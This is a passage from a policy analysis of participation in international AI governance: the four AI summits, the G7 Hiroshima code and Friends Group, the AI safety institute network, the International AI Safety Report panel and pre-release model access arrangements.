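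On 30 October 2023, more than 100 organisations and individuals published an open letter to Sunak. Three British groups coordinated it: the Open Rights Group, the trade union federation TUC, and Connected by Data, which campaigns on data policy. The signatories called the summit a "closed door event" and said it had marginalised the "communities and workers most affected by AI" (Cantwell-Corn, 2023, *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a "missed opportunity"*). ARTICLE 19, a freedom of expression organisation, called the guest list "far from inclusive".

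Their complaint overlaps only partly with the exclusion of countries. They wanted trade unions, rights groups and affected communities to have an equal seat, and a summit of 193 governments could have excluded those groups just as much. Mozilla and the AI Now Institute backed the letter, and both the Mozilla Foundation and AI Now were on the guest list, so the government had invited some of its critics, though from a much narrower range of groups than the letter called for.

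Sebastián Lehuedé, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, argued in a blog post that week that representation "was never a goal" of the summit and that its agenda suited the AI industry better than countries already living with AI's social and environmental harms. He described residents of Cerrillos, a district of Santiago in Chile, who were opposing a Google data centre that they expected to draw 169 litres of water a second during a severe drought. He also pointed to workers in Kenya who label training data for less than two dollars an hour.

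Chile and Kenya both endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, but the summit concentrated on two risks, misuse of AI and loss of control over it, and neither covered water use or data labellers' pay. Lehuedé's examples therefore support his criticism of the agenda better than his criticism of the guest list, because these subjects were left out even though the governments concerned took part. The British government answered that other forums already dealt with wider social harms and that the summit should not duplicate their work.

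His claim about the numbers was better supported. The week before the Bletchley summit, 20 Latin American and Caribbean countries had signed an agreement to seek a common voice in AI governance. Only two countries from the region endorsed the Bletchley Declaration.

### Two groups in Seoul

South Korea and Britain co-hosted the second summit on 21 and 22 May 2024. It was a smaller event, held partly online, and attendance fell. CSIS's *The AI Seoul Summit* (2024) says that it followed the Bletchley invitation list, with China again invited only to the ministerial meeting.

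Two sets of governments issued documents at the Seoul summit, and the documents' similar titles are easy to confuse. *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, reproduces them all. On the first day, leaders met by video and agreed the Seoul Declaration, with an annex that led to the network of AI safety institutes. The leaders came from Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom, the United States and the EU. Exactly the same participants had attended Bletchley's inner session on testing. CSIS writes that the leaders' session brought together the same governments as the first summit, but this is true only of that inner session, since the full Bletchley summit had a different list of participants.

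The next day, ministers from 27 countries and the EU adopted the Seoul Ministerial Statement, the text that the Advisory Body counted. Brazil, China and Ireland were on the Bletchley list but not this one, and Mexico and New Zealand were added, which left the regional balance almost unchanged.

Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, in *Results of Parliamentary Vice-Minister for Internal Affairs and Communications, Nishida Shoji's participation* (2024), named 19 governments as the main participants in the ministers' sessions. China is on the list but did not adopt the statement. Nine governments that are not on the list did adopt it: Chile, Indonesia, Israel, Italy, Kenya, Mexico, the Netherlands, New Zealand and Nigeria. Some of them may have sent junior officials or joined remotely. But if the list is nearly complete, Rwanda was the only African government to attend in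 person and no Latin American government did, although five states from the two regions adopted the statement.

The ten leaders' session was the least representative meeting in the series. They wrote in their declaration that "all states will be affected" by the benefits and risks of AI, and they promised to include a wide range of stakeholders in future conversations.

### Paris opens the doors

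France hosted the third summit on 10 and 11 February 2025 and co-chaired it with India. France dropped the British idea of a small, focused discussion. The AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) reports participants from over 100 countries, a figure that includes companies, researchers and civil society as well as governments. Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2025) wrote that Australia had joined more than 90 other countries.

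France had its own reasons to want a large summit, since it was trying to attract interest and investment in its AI sector. CSIS notes that France announced commitments of more than €109 billion. The agenda was also broader, and much of the final statement covered work, energy use and public-interest AI.

A smaller group of countries prepared the summit, though this group was less exclusive than the leaders' session in Seoul. Australia says it belonged to the steering committee and working groups that led the summit's outcomes. Chile, Finland, France, Germany, India, Kenya, Morocco, Nigeria and Slovenia founded a platform for public-interest AI projects. Five of these nine are usually classed as developing countries. Malaysia did not sign the statement but co-chaired official side events with Australia, so a count of endorsements misses its participation.

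Published totals of the countries that signed differ slightly. The first list, which the French president's office issued on 11 February, numbers 58 countries but includes Estonia twice, so the actual total is 57, including the Vatican. The Canadian government's version adds Cambodia, making 58, of which 57 are UN members. French officials had said that more countries might sign after the event, according to Business Recorder's *US, Britain have not signed Paris AI summit declaration* (2025), and this probably explains most of the differences. The first list also includes seven international bodies and eight other organisations, among them the company Hugging Face and a European consumer group.

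The number of signatories doubled between Bletchley and Paris, but most of the new ones were European. Thirty-five UN members that were not on the original Bletchley list signed in Paris. They included the 21 EU members that Britain had left out, which the EU had already represented at Bletchley. Only four were from Africa (Djibouti, Morocco, Senegal and South Africa) and two from Latin America (Mexico and Uruguay).

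### Why the United States and Britain did not sign

China signed the Paris summit's main declaration, but the United States and Britain declined to, as Hallam (2025) reported in *US, UK decline to sign Paris AI summit declaration*. Britain had founded the summit series, and most frontier AI companies are based in the United States.

Washington gave no immediate explanation. The closest it came was a speech in Paris by the US vice president, JD Vance, who warned that too much regulation could "kill a transformative industry" (BBC, *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*). Britain cited national security and global governance. In a July 2025 letter to a member of the House of Lords, the British minister Baroness Twycross (2025) wrote that the government had agreed with much of the declaration and had signed separate agreements at the summit on sustainability and cybersecurity.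 But it thought the text did too little on "harder questions around national security", in addition to the complaint about global governance that its spokesperson had made at the time.

The two countries refused to sign for different reasons. Vance objected to regulation, while Britain wanted a more substantial text, at least on security. CSIS also describes their reasons as very different.

One could argue that the wider guest list in France led Britain and the United States not to sign, because more guests meant more subjects, and the security-minded British found the resulting text thin. This explains the American refusal poorly, since Vance objected to regulation, not to who had come. A year later both countries endorsed the New Delhi declaration, which had far more supporters, so a large meeting does not in itself drive them away. But that declaration requires little on frontier risk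 and may have been easier to accept.

The French government responded by playing down the declaration's value, according to heise online's *AI summit in Paris*. Newspapers focused on the two refusals, but many other countries also did not sign. If Australia's figure of more than 90 others refers to governments, over 30 of those present are missing from the list of signatories. Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia and Türkiye had endorsed the Bletchley and Seoul texts but did not sign in Paris.

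### New Delhi and the other 118

India hosted the fourth summit, the first in the Global South, from 16 to 20 February 2026. *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* (2026), an article in a DeepLearning.AI newsletter, put the attendance in the hundreds of thousands, with over 100 countries represented. Bolivia, Brazil, France, Mauritius, Spain and Sri Lanka sent their leaders. One participant described the Chinese presence as "almost nonexistent", because the dates fell during the Chinese New Year holiday, but China still endorsed the declaration.

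India said it wanted to spread the benefits of AI to everyone, and it organized the summit around seven themes, including skills, scientific research and access to computing resources. That was a reason to invite as many countries as possible, whereas Britain had reason to invite few because it wanted a focused discussion of dangerous models.

About 118 countries took part in the New Delhi summit, according to The Pioneer's *81 nations back New Delhi Declaration on AI* (2026). The UN body's count of states in none of the seven initiatives it examined is also 118, by coincidence.

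The AI Impact Summit's New Delhi Declaration came out late on Saturday 21 February, a day after most people expected it, as Nolan (2026) reported in *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*. It had 88 endorsers at the time. The Pioneer has 81 in its headline but 88 in its text, and the Indian government also gives 88. By 24 February, Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala had joined, bringing the total to 91, according to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026). One more country has joined since, so there are now 92 endorsers: 90 countries, the EU and a UN fund for agriculture.

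If the attendance figure is right, at least 28 countries attended without endorsing the text. The number could be higher because some endorsers may not have attended.

The new signatories came from a much wider range of regions than in Paris. Of the 39 states that endorsed the New Delhi text but had not signed the Paris one, 32 belong to the African, Asia-Pacific or Latin American and Caribbean groups. Many are near India or have ties to it. The list includes every South Asian country except Afghanistan and Pakistan, four of the five Central Asian republics, and the Indian Ocean states of Maldives, Mauritius and Seychelles. It also includes Fiji, Guyana, Suriname, and Trinidad and Tobago, which have large communities of Indian descent. France had added more European countries, and India seems to have drawn on its own neighbours and ties in the same way.

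Gaps remain where neither host had that kind of reach. Of the 12 Pacific island states in the UN, only Fiji has endorsed the text. In South-East Asia, Malaysia, Thailand and Vietnam have not endorsed it. Much of West and Central Africa has not either, including Cameroon, Côte d'Ivoire, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Ghana.

The US delegation endorsed the declaration, but Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, rejected centralised oversight of AI in his speech and urged other countries to build on American technology. Nolan found that people who had hoped for a coalition of middle powers left disappointed, and that some policymakers thought the event felt more like a trade fair than a diplomatic meeting.

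### South Africa, Nigeria, Argentina and Türkiye

Four large countries are absent from the New Delhi list. Their records at earlier summits differ, so a single reason is unlikely to explain all four absences.

| Country | Bletchley | Seoul (ministers) | Paris | New Delhi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argentina | No | No | No | No |
| Nigeria | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| South Africa | No | No | Yes | No |
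| Türkiye | Yes | Yes | No | No |

Nigeria had endorsed all three earlier texts and helped to found the public-interest platform in Paris, so a general objection to summit declarations can't be its reason for not signing the fourth. South Africa had also signed in Paris. Türkiye endorsed only the two texts with the shortest lists of signatories. Argentina has endorsed none of the four, but the hosts of Bletchley and Seoul did not list it among their guests, so we can infer little from its absence there.

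A country's name may be missing because its government refused, its officials had not finished clearing the text, or nobody with authority was there to agree to it. Delay is a plausible explanation. Three countries joined within days of the New Delhi deadline, and New Zealand took almost a year to join the Bletchley Declaration, though it is unlikely to have had strong objections. None of this establishes why the four are missing, but it does mean that their absence is only weak evidence of disagreement with India or with the declaration.

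Only 18 states endorsed all four of the main texts from Bletchley, Paris and New Delhi and the ministers' statement from Seoul, or 19 counting New Zealand's late signature. Kenya and Rwanda are the only African states among them, and Chile is the only Latin American one. China, the United Kingdom and the United States each endorsed three of the four texts.

### What a host can change

The list has grown quickly and been unsteady because the summits have no formal membership. France and India could invite scores of new countries without asking earlier participants for permission. Amending a treaty to admit those countries might have taken years, and in a club that decides by consensus, a single member could have blocked their admission. The lack of rules has so far been an advantage for countries outside the original group.

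The next host could leave out a country that has attended every summit since Bletchley, and that country would have nothing to appeal to. The host can also hold a small session within a large summit, as Britain did in 2023, and record that session's conclusions in a separate document. The number of signatures on the main declaration would then overstate how open the summit was.

The host also chooses the subject. The summit's name changed from "Safety" at Bletchley to "Action" in Paris and "Impact" in New Delhi, and the guest list grew as the subject broadened, so it is hard to say whether the developing countries that joined later have entered the discussion that began at Bletchley or a different one in the same series. The ten countries and the EU that met in 2023 to discuss testing have never opened that session to other countries.

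The summits also have no permanent office to keep records, which helps explain why the British government's lists differ on Chile, Mexico and New Zealand, and why Estonia could be listed twice in Paris. No one holds the summits to a timetable either. CSIS reports that participants at Bletchley wanted a summit every six months. According to Computer Weekly, Britain announced there that South Korea would host the next one and France would host another a year after Bletchley. Seoul took place on schedule, Paris three months late, and New Delhi a year after Paris.

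The next host will have to decide whom to invite, with precedents ranging from 28 countries to well over 100.

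## How the G7 wrote its AI code and admitted other countries as supporters

The G7 has a fixed membership, so it could write its AI code without first deciding whom to invite. The seven countries and the European Union wrote the code in about five months of 2023, then asked other governments to support it. By March 2026 the supporters' group had 66 members, including the G7 members themselves. At most 12 of the 66 were among the 118 states that the UN's Advisory Body had found to be in none of the seven AI governance initiatives it examined.

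### From a mandate to a code

The Hiroshima process began with a passage in the communiqué that G7 leaders issued on 20 May 2023. They told their ministers to set up a working group for discussions by the end of the year on generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images and other content. They asked the ministers to work "in an inclusive manner" and together with the OECD and the Global Partnership on AI. Their suggested topics were governance, intellectual property, transparency, foreign disinformation and responsible use. *Results of the G7 Digital and Tech Ministers' Meeting* (2023), from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, reproduces the passage, which doesn't mention a code of conduct.

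In July and August, OECD staff compiled a report on the risks and opportunities of generative AI, based on what the G7 working group told them. Ministers met by video for an hour on 7 September. The seven countries and the EU took part, with the OECD and the Global Partnership as guests. The Global Partnership's members included Argentina, Brazil, India and Senegal, but its attendance as a guest was a poor substitute for those governments taking part themselves.

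At that meeting the G7 (2023) published ten draft principles for developers of advanced AI. The final version added an eleventh on personal data and intellectual property, which ministers had said in September they were still considering. The draft asked developers to prioritize research on societal, environmental and safety risks, while the final text lists "societal, safety and security risks". A separate principle still encourages AI that helps with the climate crisis, but it does not address the environmental damage AI may cause. Critics of the Bletchley summit, held the same week the final text came out, were complaining about that damage.

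On 30 October G7 leaders welcomed the principles and the code based on them. In the same statement they told ministers to consult governments, companies, academics and civil society beyond the G7, "including developing and emerging economies". The main texts were already finished, though some outsiders had probably commented earlier, since ministers had promised outreach in September and later thanked people around the world for taking part in consultations. The statements don't identify which outside governments, if any, took part.

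G7 ministers endorsed the whole package on 1 December. It now included a version of the principles for everyone who builds or uses advanced AI, with a twelfth principle, on digital literacy and responsible use. The ministers called the package the "first successful international framework" of its kind and wrote that it showed "democracies can act quickly". The first item in their plan for 2024 was to "broaden support" for the principles and the code among other governments, rather than to involve those governments in drafting.

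### What the code asks of developers

The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* offers "voluntary guidance" to organisations that build the most advanced systems. Its 11 actions follow the 11 principles. Under the code, developers should assess and reduce risks before and after release, look for vulnerabilities and misuse once the system is in use, and publish what the system can and cannot do. They should also share information about incidents, disclose their risk management policies, and protect their systems against intruders and insiders.

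Under the remaining principles, developers should label AI-generated content, research risks, work on problems in areas such as health and education, support technical standards, and protect personal data and intellectual property.

The principles leave most of the judgement to the developer. They call for "appropriate measures" and for watermarks "where technically feasible", and they specify no level of risk at which a company should hold a model back. Most countries that support the principles have very little to do under them, because few of those countries have a company that builds frontier AI. Support also gives governments without such a company no new power over the foreign companies whose models their citizens use.

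### How the OECD collects companies' reports

The G7 had no way of knowing whether companies followed the code. In 2024, under Italy's presidency, its working group asked the OECD to design a way to find out, according to the UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024). The OECD's questionnaire opened to companies in February 2025.

A participating organisation answers questions about each of the code's 11 actions and attests that its answers are true to the best of its knowledge. Under the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, organisations report every year and the OECD publishes their answers in full. OECD staff check that the organisation is in an eligible jurisdiction, that it has answered every question and that its links work, but they do not check whether the answers are true. The OECD can remove an organisation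 from its public list if the answers prove inaccurate or the organisation acts contrary to them, but someone else would usually have to discover the problem.

The first round produced 25 reports, according to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*. In *Cultivating Cooperation through Sustained Dialogue*, Ayako Takemi puts the number of first reports published in 2025 at 19. The two figures probably come from different dates.

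On 28 May 2026 the OECD launched version 2.0, after a pilot with organisations from seven countries. It has a simpler form and separate questions for companies that develop models, build applications on them or use them. It also takes account of AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. The OECD (2026) wanted more small and medium-sized companies to take part, and more than 50 organisations promised to report. They include Amazon, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, the Paris transport operator RATP, the online retailer Zalando and Fayston Preparatory School in South Korea, but none of the leading Chinese developers.

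These are promises rather than completed reports, and many come from organisations that only use AI or build products on other companies' models. The growth in numbers is therefore weak evidence of how closely frontier developers follow the code. The change may suit countries outside the G7, since far more of them have companies that use AI than companies that build advanced models.

### What a supporter accepts

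Fumio Kishida, then Japan's prime minister, announced the Friends Group at an OECD meeting in Paris in May 2024. Nordot (2024) reported that he wanted to work through a framework of "like-minded nations". Neither China nor Russia has joined.

Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (2025) says a country joins by declaring its support for the "spirit" of the Hiroshima process. Kishida went further, saying that members would work to put the principles and the code into practice, according to Digital Watch's *The Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group kicks off*. But both called the group voluntary, and neither description includes a requirement to pass a law or report on progress.

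Friends Group members can propose joint projects, compare the code with their own rules and help write the group's action plans. They can also ask for changes to the principles and the code, but the G7 decides whether to make them. In 2023 the G7 said that it would review and update both after consulting others, and it gave later supporters no vote.

The group began with 49 countries and regions. Kenya, Brunei, Nigeria, Israel, Cambodia and Vietnam joined in 2024, according to notices from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications. Malaysia, Indonesia and Egypt joined in 2025, bringing the total to 58 (57 countries and the EU) by October. By March 2026 the total was 66.

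Comparing the ministry's October 2025 list with the 75 states in the UN body's seven initiatives shows how little the two groups differ.

| UN group | States | In the Friends Group, October 2025 | Of these, in none of the seven initiatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| African | 54 | 3 | 0 |
| Asia-Pacific | 54 | 13 | 6 |
| Eastern European | 23 | 12 | 0 |
| Latin American and Caribbean | 33 | 5 | 0 |
| Western European and Others | 29 | 24 | 0 |
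| **All** | **193** | **57** | **6** |

The six are Brunei, Cambodia, Laos, Malaysia, Thailand and Vietnam, all in South-East Asia, where Japan has close ties and runs other AI programmes. Japan seems to have brought in countries from its own region, as France and India did when they hosted summits. The group includes all 27 EU countries but only three African ones, Egypt, Kenya and Nigeria.

Eight more members joined between October 2025 and March 2026. Peru and Switzerland must be among them, because both sent ministers to the group's March meeting, where Brazil was the only observer. Both were already among the 75, so at most six of the new members can come from the 118. The group therefore still includes only six to 12 of the 118.

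The Friends Group includes Brunei, Laos, Malaysia and Vietnam, which endorsed neither text from the larger summits in Paris and New Delhi. Counting the group alongside the seven initiatives and those two summits would reduce the number of states in none of them from 87 to at most 83.

### The Tokyo meeting and its action plan

The Friends Group held its second in-person meeting in Tokyo on 15 and 16 March 2026, with the OECD and the World Bank as co-hosts. According to *Outcome of the Second In-Person Meeting of the Hiroshima AI Process* (2026), published by Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, 34 of the 66 members attended. Slides from the ministry record that about 40 came to the first meeting in February 2025, when the group had 55 members. Governments can do very little after joining, and the share attending fell from almost three-quarters to about half.

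Several of the countries that attended had small roles in other forums. Nine countries, including Cambodia, Laos and Malaysia, sent ministers or officials of similar rank. The Malaysian and Cambodian ministers gave the keynote speeches. Participants then split into four rooms and spent about three hours discussing governance and the use of AI.

The meeting produced an action plan of voluntary projects for the following year. The Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group (2026) names who will lead each one. The only governments on the list are Egypt, Japan, Singapore and Thailand. The list also includes eleven companies, among them Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, so the companies whose conduct the code is meant to guide outnumber the governments leading projects.

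Some of the projects could give developing countries a say. Thailand is to host a workshop where South-East Asian officials test and comment on an OECD toolkit for writing AI policy. Singapore and Japan plan to compare the Hiroshima code with the AI governance guide from ASEAN, the association of South-East Asian states. The World Bank and Japan will train officials from member countries.

Other entries mostly describe what a company already does. Autodesk, which makes design software, says it has published over 40 "transparency cards" about its products. Little of the text concerns frontier risk. The clearest mention of it is an offer by SaferAI, a European non-profit, to run a workshop on large-scale risks to society.

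### Two other texts that countries can join later

The OECD's principles, which OECD members revised in 2024, work similarly. An outside government that adopts them gains no vote in the OECD Council, which approves any later changes. At least 47 UN members now support the principles, including Saudi Arabia, which adopted them after the UN body's count.

Countries apply to join the Global Partnership on AI as members, and the existing members decide whether to admit them. In July 2024 the partnership merged with the OECD's work on AI, which gave it 44 member countries: the 38 in the OECD, plus Argentina, Brazil, India, Senegal, Serbia and Singapore. All 44 are among the 75 states in the UN count. According to the OECD, the partnership's ministers have also listed wider participation in the G7's Hiroshima reports among their priorities.

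The Council of Europe's convention is much harder to join. Only the states that took part in the drafting, and the EU, can simply sign it. A Council of Europe treaty office note from January 2025 explains what everyone else must do:

1. The country waits until the convention is in force.
2. Its foreign minister normally writes to the Secretary General to ask for an invitation.
3. Council of Europe staff consult all the member states and the convention's other parties.
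4. The parties must agree unanimously before the Committee of Ministers, which represents the member states, can issue the invitation.
5. The country has five years to accept, and it must help to pay for the monitoring of the convention.

These rules apply to 137 UN members, including all 118 that the UN body found were in none of the initiatives. A single party could block any of these countries. Even Cameroon, Ecuador and Ghana, the drafting committee's new observers, would have to wait for an invitation.

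The convention is not yet in force. According to the Council of Europe, it needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe members, and takes effect on the first day of the month after three months have passed since that requirement was met. In late October 2026 the Dutch government's treaty database showed only one ratification, by the EU, which is not a Council of Europe member. Even if four more signatories ratified in early December 2026, the convention could not take effect before April 2027. No African state is among the 21 signatories, which are 15 Council of Europe members, the EU, Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay.

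The Council of Europe has said that countries "from all over the world" will be eligible to join the convention once it is in force, but this only means that they may apply. A country that joins gains more than a Friends Group member does, because it becomes one of the parties whose consent every later applicant needs.

### Évian, where leaders did not mention the process

Tanner and colleagues found no reference to the Hiroshima process in the leaders' texts from the G7's 2026 summit in Évian. The summit took place less than three weeks after the OECD had launched its new reporting form alongside a G7 ministers' meeting.

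On the last day, the leaders discussed AI at a working lunch with the heads of AI companies. The guest list included Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Salesforce. The Policy Center for the New South, a Moroccan think tank, described the companies as "quasi-diplomatic players, almost on a level with national leaders". Discussions also covered supply chains and sharing information about incidents. The main published result on AI was a declaration on protecting children online, which includes measures on chatbots and AI-generated abuse material.

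According to *The Company They Keep* (Behram, 2026), the United Arab Emirates was a guest alongside Kenya and the four other partner countries. The G7 Research Group at the University of Toronto counted 182 commitments in the summit's nine statements and found that some or all of the partners supported most of them. The partners were therefore more closely connected to the G7's work than members of the Friends Group are. But all six guest countries were already in at least one of the UN body's seven initiatives, so none of the 118 countries that are in none of them benefited.

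Access to American models was a concern at the lunch because Washington had just blocked foreign nationals from using Anthropic's most powerful models. Euronews (2026) reported that Western allies now realised they too could lose access "at a moment's notice". Chatham House's *Macron's Evian summit shows the limits Trump places on the G7* (2026) found that the summit left questions about the use of American and Chinese AI in other countries unaddressed. According to the paper, the other six G7 members and the partners would have welcomed the company chiefs' apparent support for fairer access. Most of the G7 depended on Washington's decision about access, as countries outside the group did.

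The G7's ministers and the OECD were still working on the process in May, so the leaders' silence doesn't mean that the G7 has dropped it. The silence does show how little influence the supporters have, because dozens of governments had declared their support for the G7's texts and this did not oblige the leaders to mention them.

### Whether joining later is too slow

The UN's Advisory Body objected that opening a text to later supporters widens participation too slowly. The Friends Group's membership supports this. Two of the 118 states, Laos and Thailand, were in it at the start, and four more had joined by October 2025. At that pace, the remaining 112 would take about 40 years to join. If all six unidentified newcomers of early 2026 came from the 118, it would take closer to 20. Real membership won't grow so steadily, and some countries may never want to join, but either pace is too slow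 for a technology that changes within months. By contrast, India's summit brought in 29 of the 118 with a single declaration.

Japan's case for the group is based on what members do after they join. *AI Diplomacy*, a page from Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, describes the group as a way to spread use of the principles and the code beyond the G7 to the Global South. It also lists a week-long visit to Japan in March 2026 for AI officials from Brazil and six South-East Asian countries. Four of those countries are among the 118. Japan also has a commercial interest, since the page gives the global expansion of Japanese AI business as an aim.

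Takemi, who has advised the Japanese government, defends the approach more generally. She argues that summit declarations alone rarely lead to lasting cooperation, and that years of questionnaires, consultations and meetings have given participants a shared vocabulary and practices they can compare. The meetings and reports she cites did take place, but they don't show that any developer has made a model safer or that a government outside the G7 has changed a decision.

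The G7 can point to how quickly it drafted the code, since it had one within about five months of its leaders' request. The Advisory Body was concerned with how quickly other countries gain a role. Faster admission would address its complaint about the number of countries involved, but new supporters would still be backing a text that others wrote. The G7 calls the code a "living document", so it could invite the supporting countries to help revise it. The 2026 changes were to the reporting form, and the code still has its 11 actions from 2023.

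## Whether attendance gives a country influence

Countries in the Hiroshima Friends Group support a code that others wrote. Technical bodies seem to offer more influence, because their members help work out how to test frontier models and what counts as evidence of danger. But a place in these bodies is harder to get than an invitation to a summit, and a member country may still see a new model long after the American government does.

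### A network of ten with no set way in

The network of AI safety institutes has been called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science since December 2025. *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), an article from the UK's AI Security Institute, lists its members as Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The same ten founded the network in 2024. Kenya is the only member that isn't a high-income economy, and none of the 118 states in the UN count belongs.

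In the founding mission statement, which the Government of Canada published, the members promised to share information and tools with countries at all levels of development, but they set out no procedure for admitting those countries. A country could join in 2024 without an institute. When Washington announced Kenya's place, Kenya had not said whether it would set one up, as CSIS noted. Since then, having an institute has not been enough to join. Germany, Brazil, Israel and China have established institutes, according to CEPA, a Washington think tank, but none of the four is on the list of members.

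Germany may be the next country to join the network. *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute* (Pralle, Frei and colleagues, 2026) reports that joint statements with Britain and France indicate that the German institute is meant to join. If so, the backing of existing members matters more than any formal test.

CSIS suggested in 2024 requiring applicants to show a minimum level of expertise. That makes sense for a body that does technical work, but it would keep out the countries with the fewest specialists, which have the most to learn from the others. *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, from the American think tank IAPS, proposes joint funding to support members that lack the resources for working groups.

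When the network began, its members had equal standing by default, and they made decisions by consensus or let each institute opt in to projects. CSIS argued that members who contribute more should have a greater say, which would favour the American and British institutes. Britain became the network's coordinator at the end of 2025, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

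The network met in Seoul in July 2026 and completed its first guidance document, which advises independent evaluators on how to choose benchmarks, keep results comparable, draw out a model's full capabilities, and record what they did. The guidance builds mainly on an existing publication by NIST, the American standards agency. Institutes in Singapore, Canada and France published papers alongside it, including French advice on what to test first when money and staff are short. The AI Security Institute mentions no Kenyan paper. Kenya may have commented on the guidance in private, but the published work credited to individual countries came from richer members.

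### Governments that nominate experts to the safety report

Governments can also join the technical debate through nominees to the expert advisory panel of the *International AI Safety Report*, but which governments have a nominee still depends on who was invited to the 2023 Bletchley Park summit. According to the UK government's notice on the report, last updated in July 2025, the panel consists of nominees from the 30 nations Britain invited, plus the EU, the OECD and the UN.

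For the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues list nominees from 29 countries.

| UN group | Countries with a nominee in 2026 |
|---|---|
| African | Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda |
| Asia-Pacific | China, India, Indonesia, Japan, Philippines, Saudi Arabia, Singapore, South Korea, United Arab Emirates |
| Eastern European | Ukraine |
| Latin American and Caribbean | Brazil, Chile, Mexico |
| Western European and Others | Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Ireland, Israel, Italy, Netherlands, New Zealand, Spain, Switzerland, Türkiye, United Kingdom |

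All 29 states are among the 75 that took part in at least one of the Advisory Body's seven initiatives. The summits have grown since 2023, but the panel has not. Ethiopia and Bangladesh could endorse the New Delhi declaration in February 2026, but neither had a nominee on the panel for the report published that month.

The missing thirtieth country is the United States. It had a nominee in July 2025, a Commerce Department lawyer, but declined to back the 2026 edition. Even so, at least ten of the 33 writers work at American universities or research groups, while only one gives an affiliation outside Europe and North America (Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy). Nominees could offer only technical feedback, so the United States probably had more influence on the text without a nominee than Kenya or Nigeria had with one.

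Organisations can also comment on the report as reviewers. The African Centre for Technology Studies reviewed it for civil society. Two companies, Digital Umuganda from Rwanda and Qhala from Kenya, reviewed it for industry, but both countries already had nominees.

### Access to models before release

An outside institute can't test an unreleased model unless the developer provides it. The leading American developers have agreements with their own government's institute, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Anthropic and OpenAI signed theirs in 2024, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed in May 2026. CAISI has run more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*. Developers also give CAISI versions with weaker safeguards, so its testers can see what a model could do if someone removed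 the protections.

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an order on earlier and wider government access. The text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), tells agencies to design a voluntary framework with developers. It would work as follows:

1. Agencies measure models' ability to carry out cyberattacks, using classified tests.
2. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
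3. The developer gives the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

The order rules out a licensing requirement. It doesn't mention foreign governments, so a foreign institute could presumably get early access only if the US government and the company both agreed to include it. Tanner and colleagues point out that the order doesn't mention testing either, and they find it unclear whether the new access will connect to CAISI's evaluations.

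Britain has been the best-placed foreign government. Its AI Security Institute has tested major American models before release, but Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, note that it has no legal power to demand access to them and relies on companies' goodwill. That goodwill looked less certain in September 2026, when Anthropic released Mythos 5.1, a model available only to approved partners, without first giving it to the institute, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. Comparable American organisations reportedly did get it. The EU's cybersecurity agency had just begun testing the older Mythos 5 after months of talks.

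Later that month, the White House wanted the US to review new models from OpenAI and Anthropic before Britain tested them, Stan (2026) reported in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*. It dropped the request within weeks, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), which cites the Telegraph. Britain's AI minister then announced that pre-release access would continue (Stan, 2026, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*).

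Britain founded the summits, coordinates the network and has one of the best-funded institutes in the world. If its access can depend on a request from the White House, a seat in the network is unlikely to secure access for Kenya. Membership also didn't bring advance warning when the United States, itself a member, restricted foreign use of Anthropic's Mythos model in June. *US Mythos restrictions unsettle AI safety institutes, South Korean official says* (Yoo, 2026) reports that the move unsettled other institutes and that delegates in Seoul asked the US government for earlier information before any similar step.

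Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) argues that shutting out foreign institutes weakens the evidence available to everyone. A second institute may catch what the first missed. Countries without early access depend on what the testers choose to pass on. Pralle and colleagues describe even Germany as substantially dependent on its partners for this information.

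### Staff, travel and time to read

The Global Dialogue in Geneva is a good test of practical barriers to attendance because every UN member had a seat. *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), by the Global Network Initiative, an alliance of technology companies, rights groups and academics, reports that the co-chairs counted 2,200 participants from "over 100 countries". If that figure covers everyone who came, dozens of member states did not attend. Many governments already have diplomats based in Geneva, so the cost of flights can't explain all of these absences.

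A small delegation also had to choose between meetings. On 7 July 2026, three UN events on AI or digital policy were running in Geneva: the Global Dialogue, the ITU's AI for Good summit and a week-long forum on the information society. Within about five weeks, governments also met in Évian, Washington, Seoul and Shanghai. A ministry with two AI specialists could not have followed all of this, even with an unlimited travel budget. Its staff would also have needed permission to enter all five host countries. Visa rules therefore give each host some control over who attends, even at formally open meetings.

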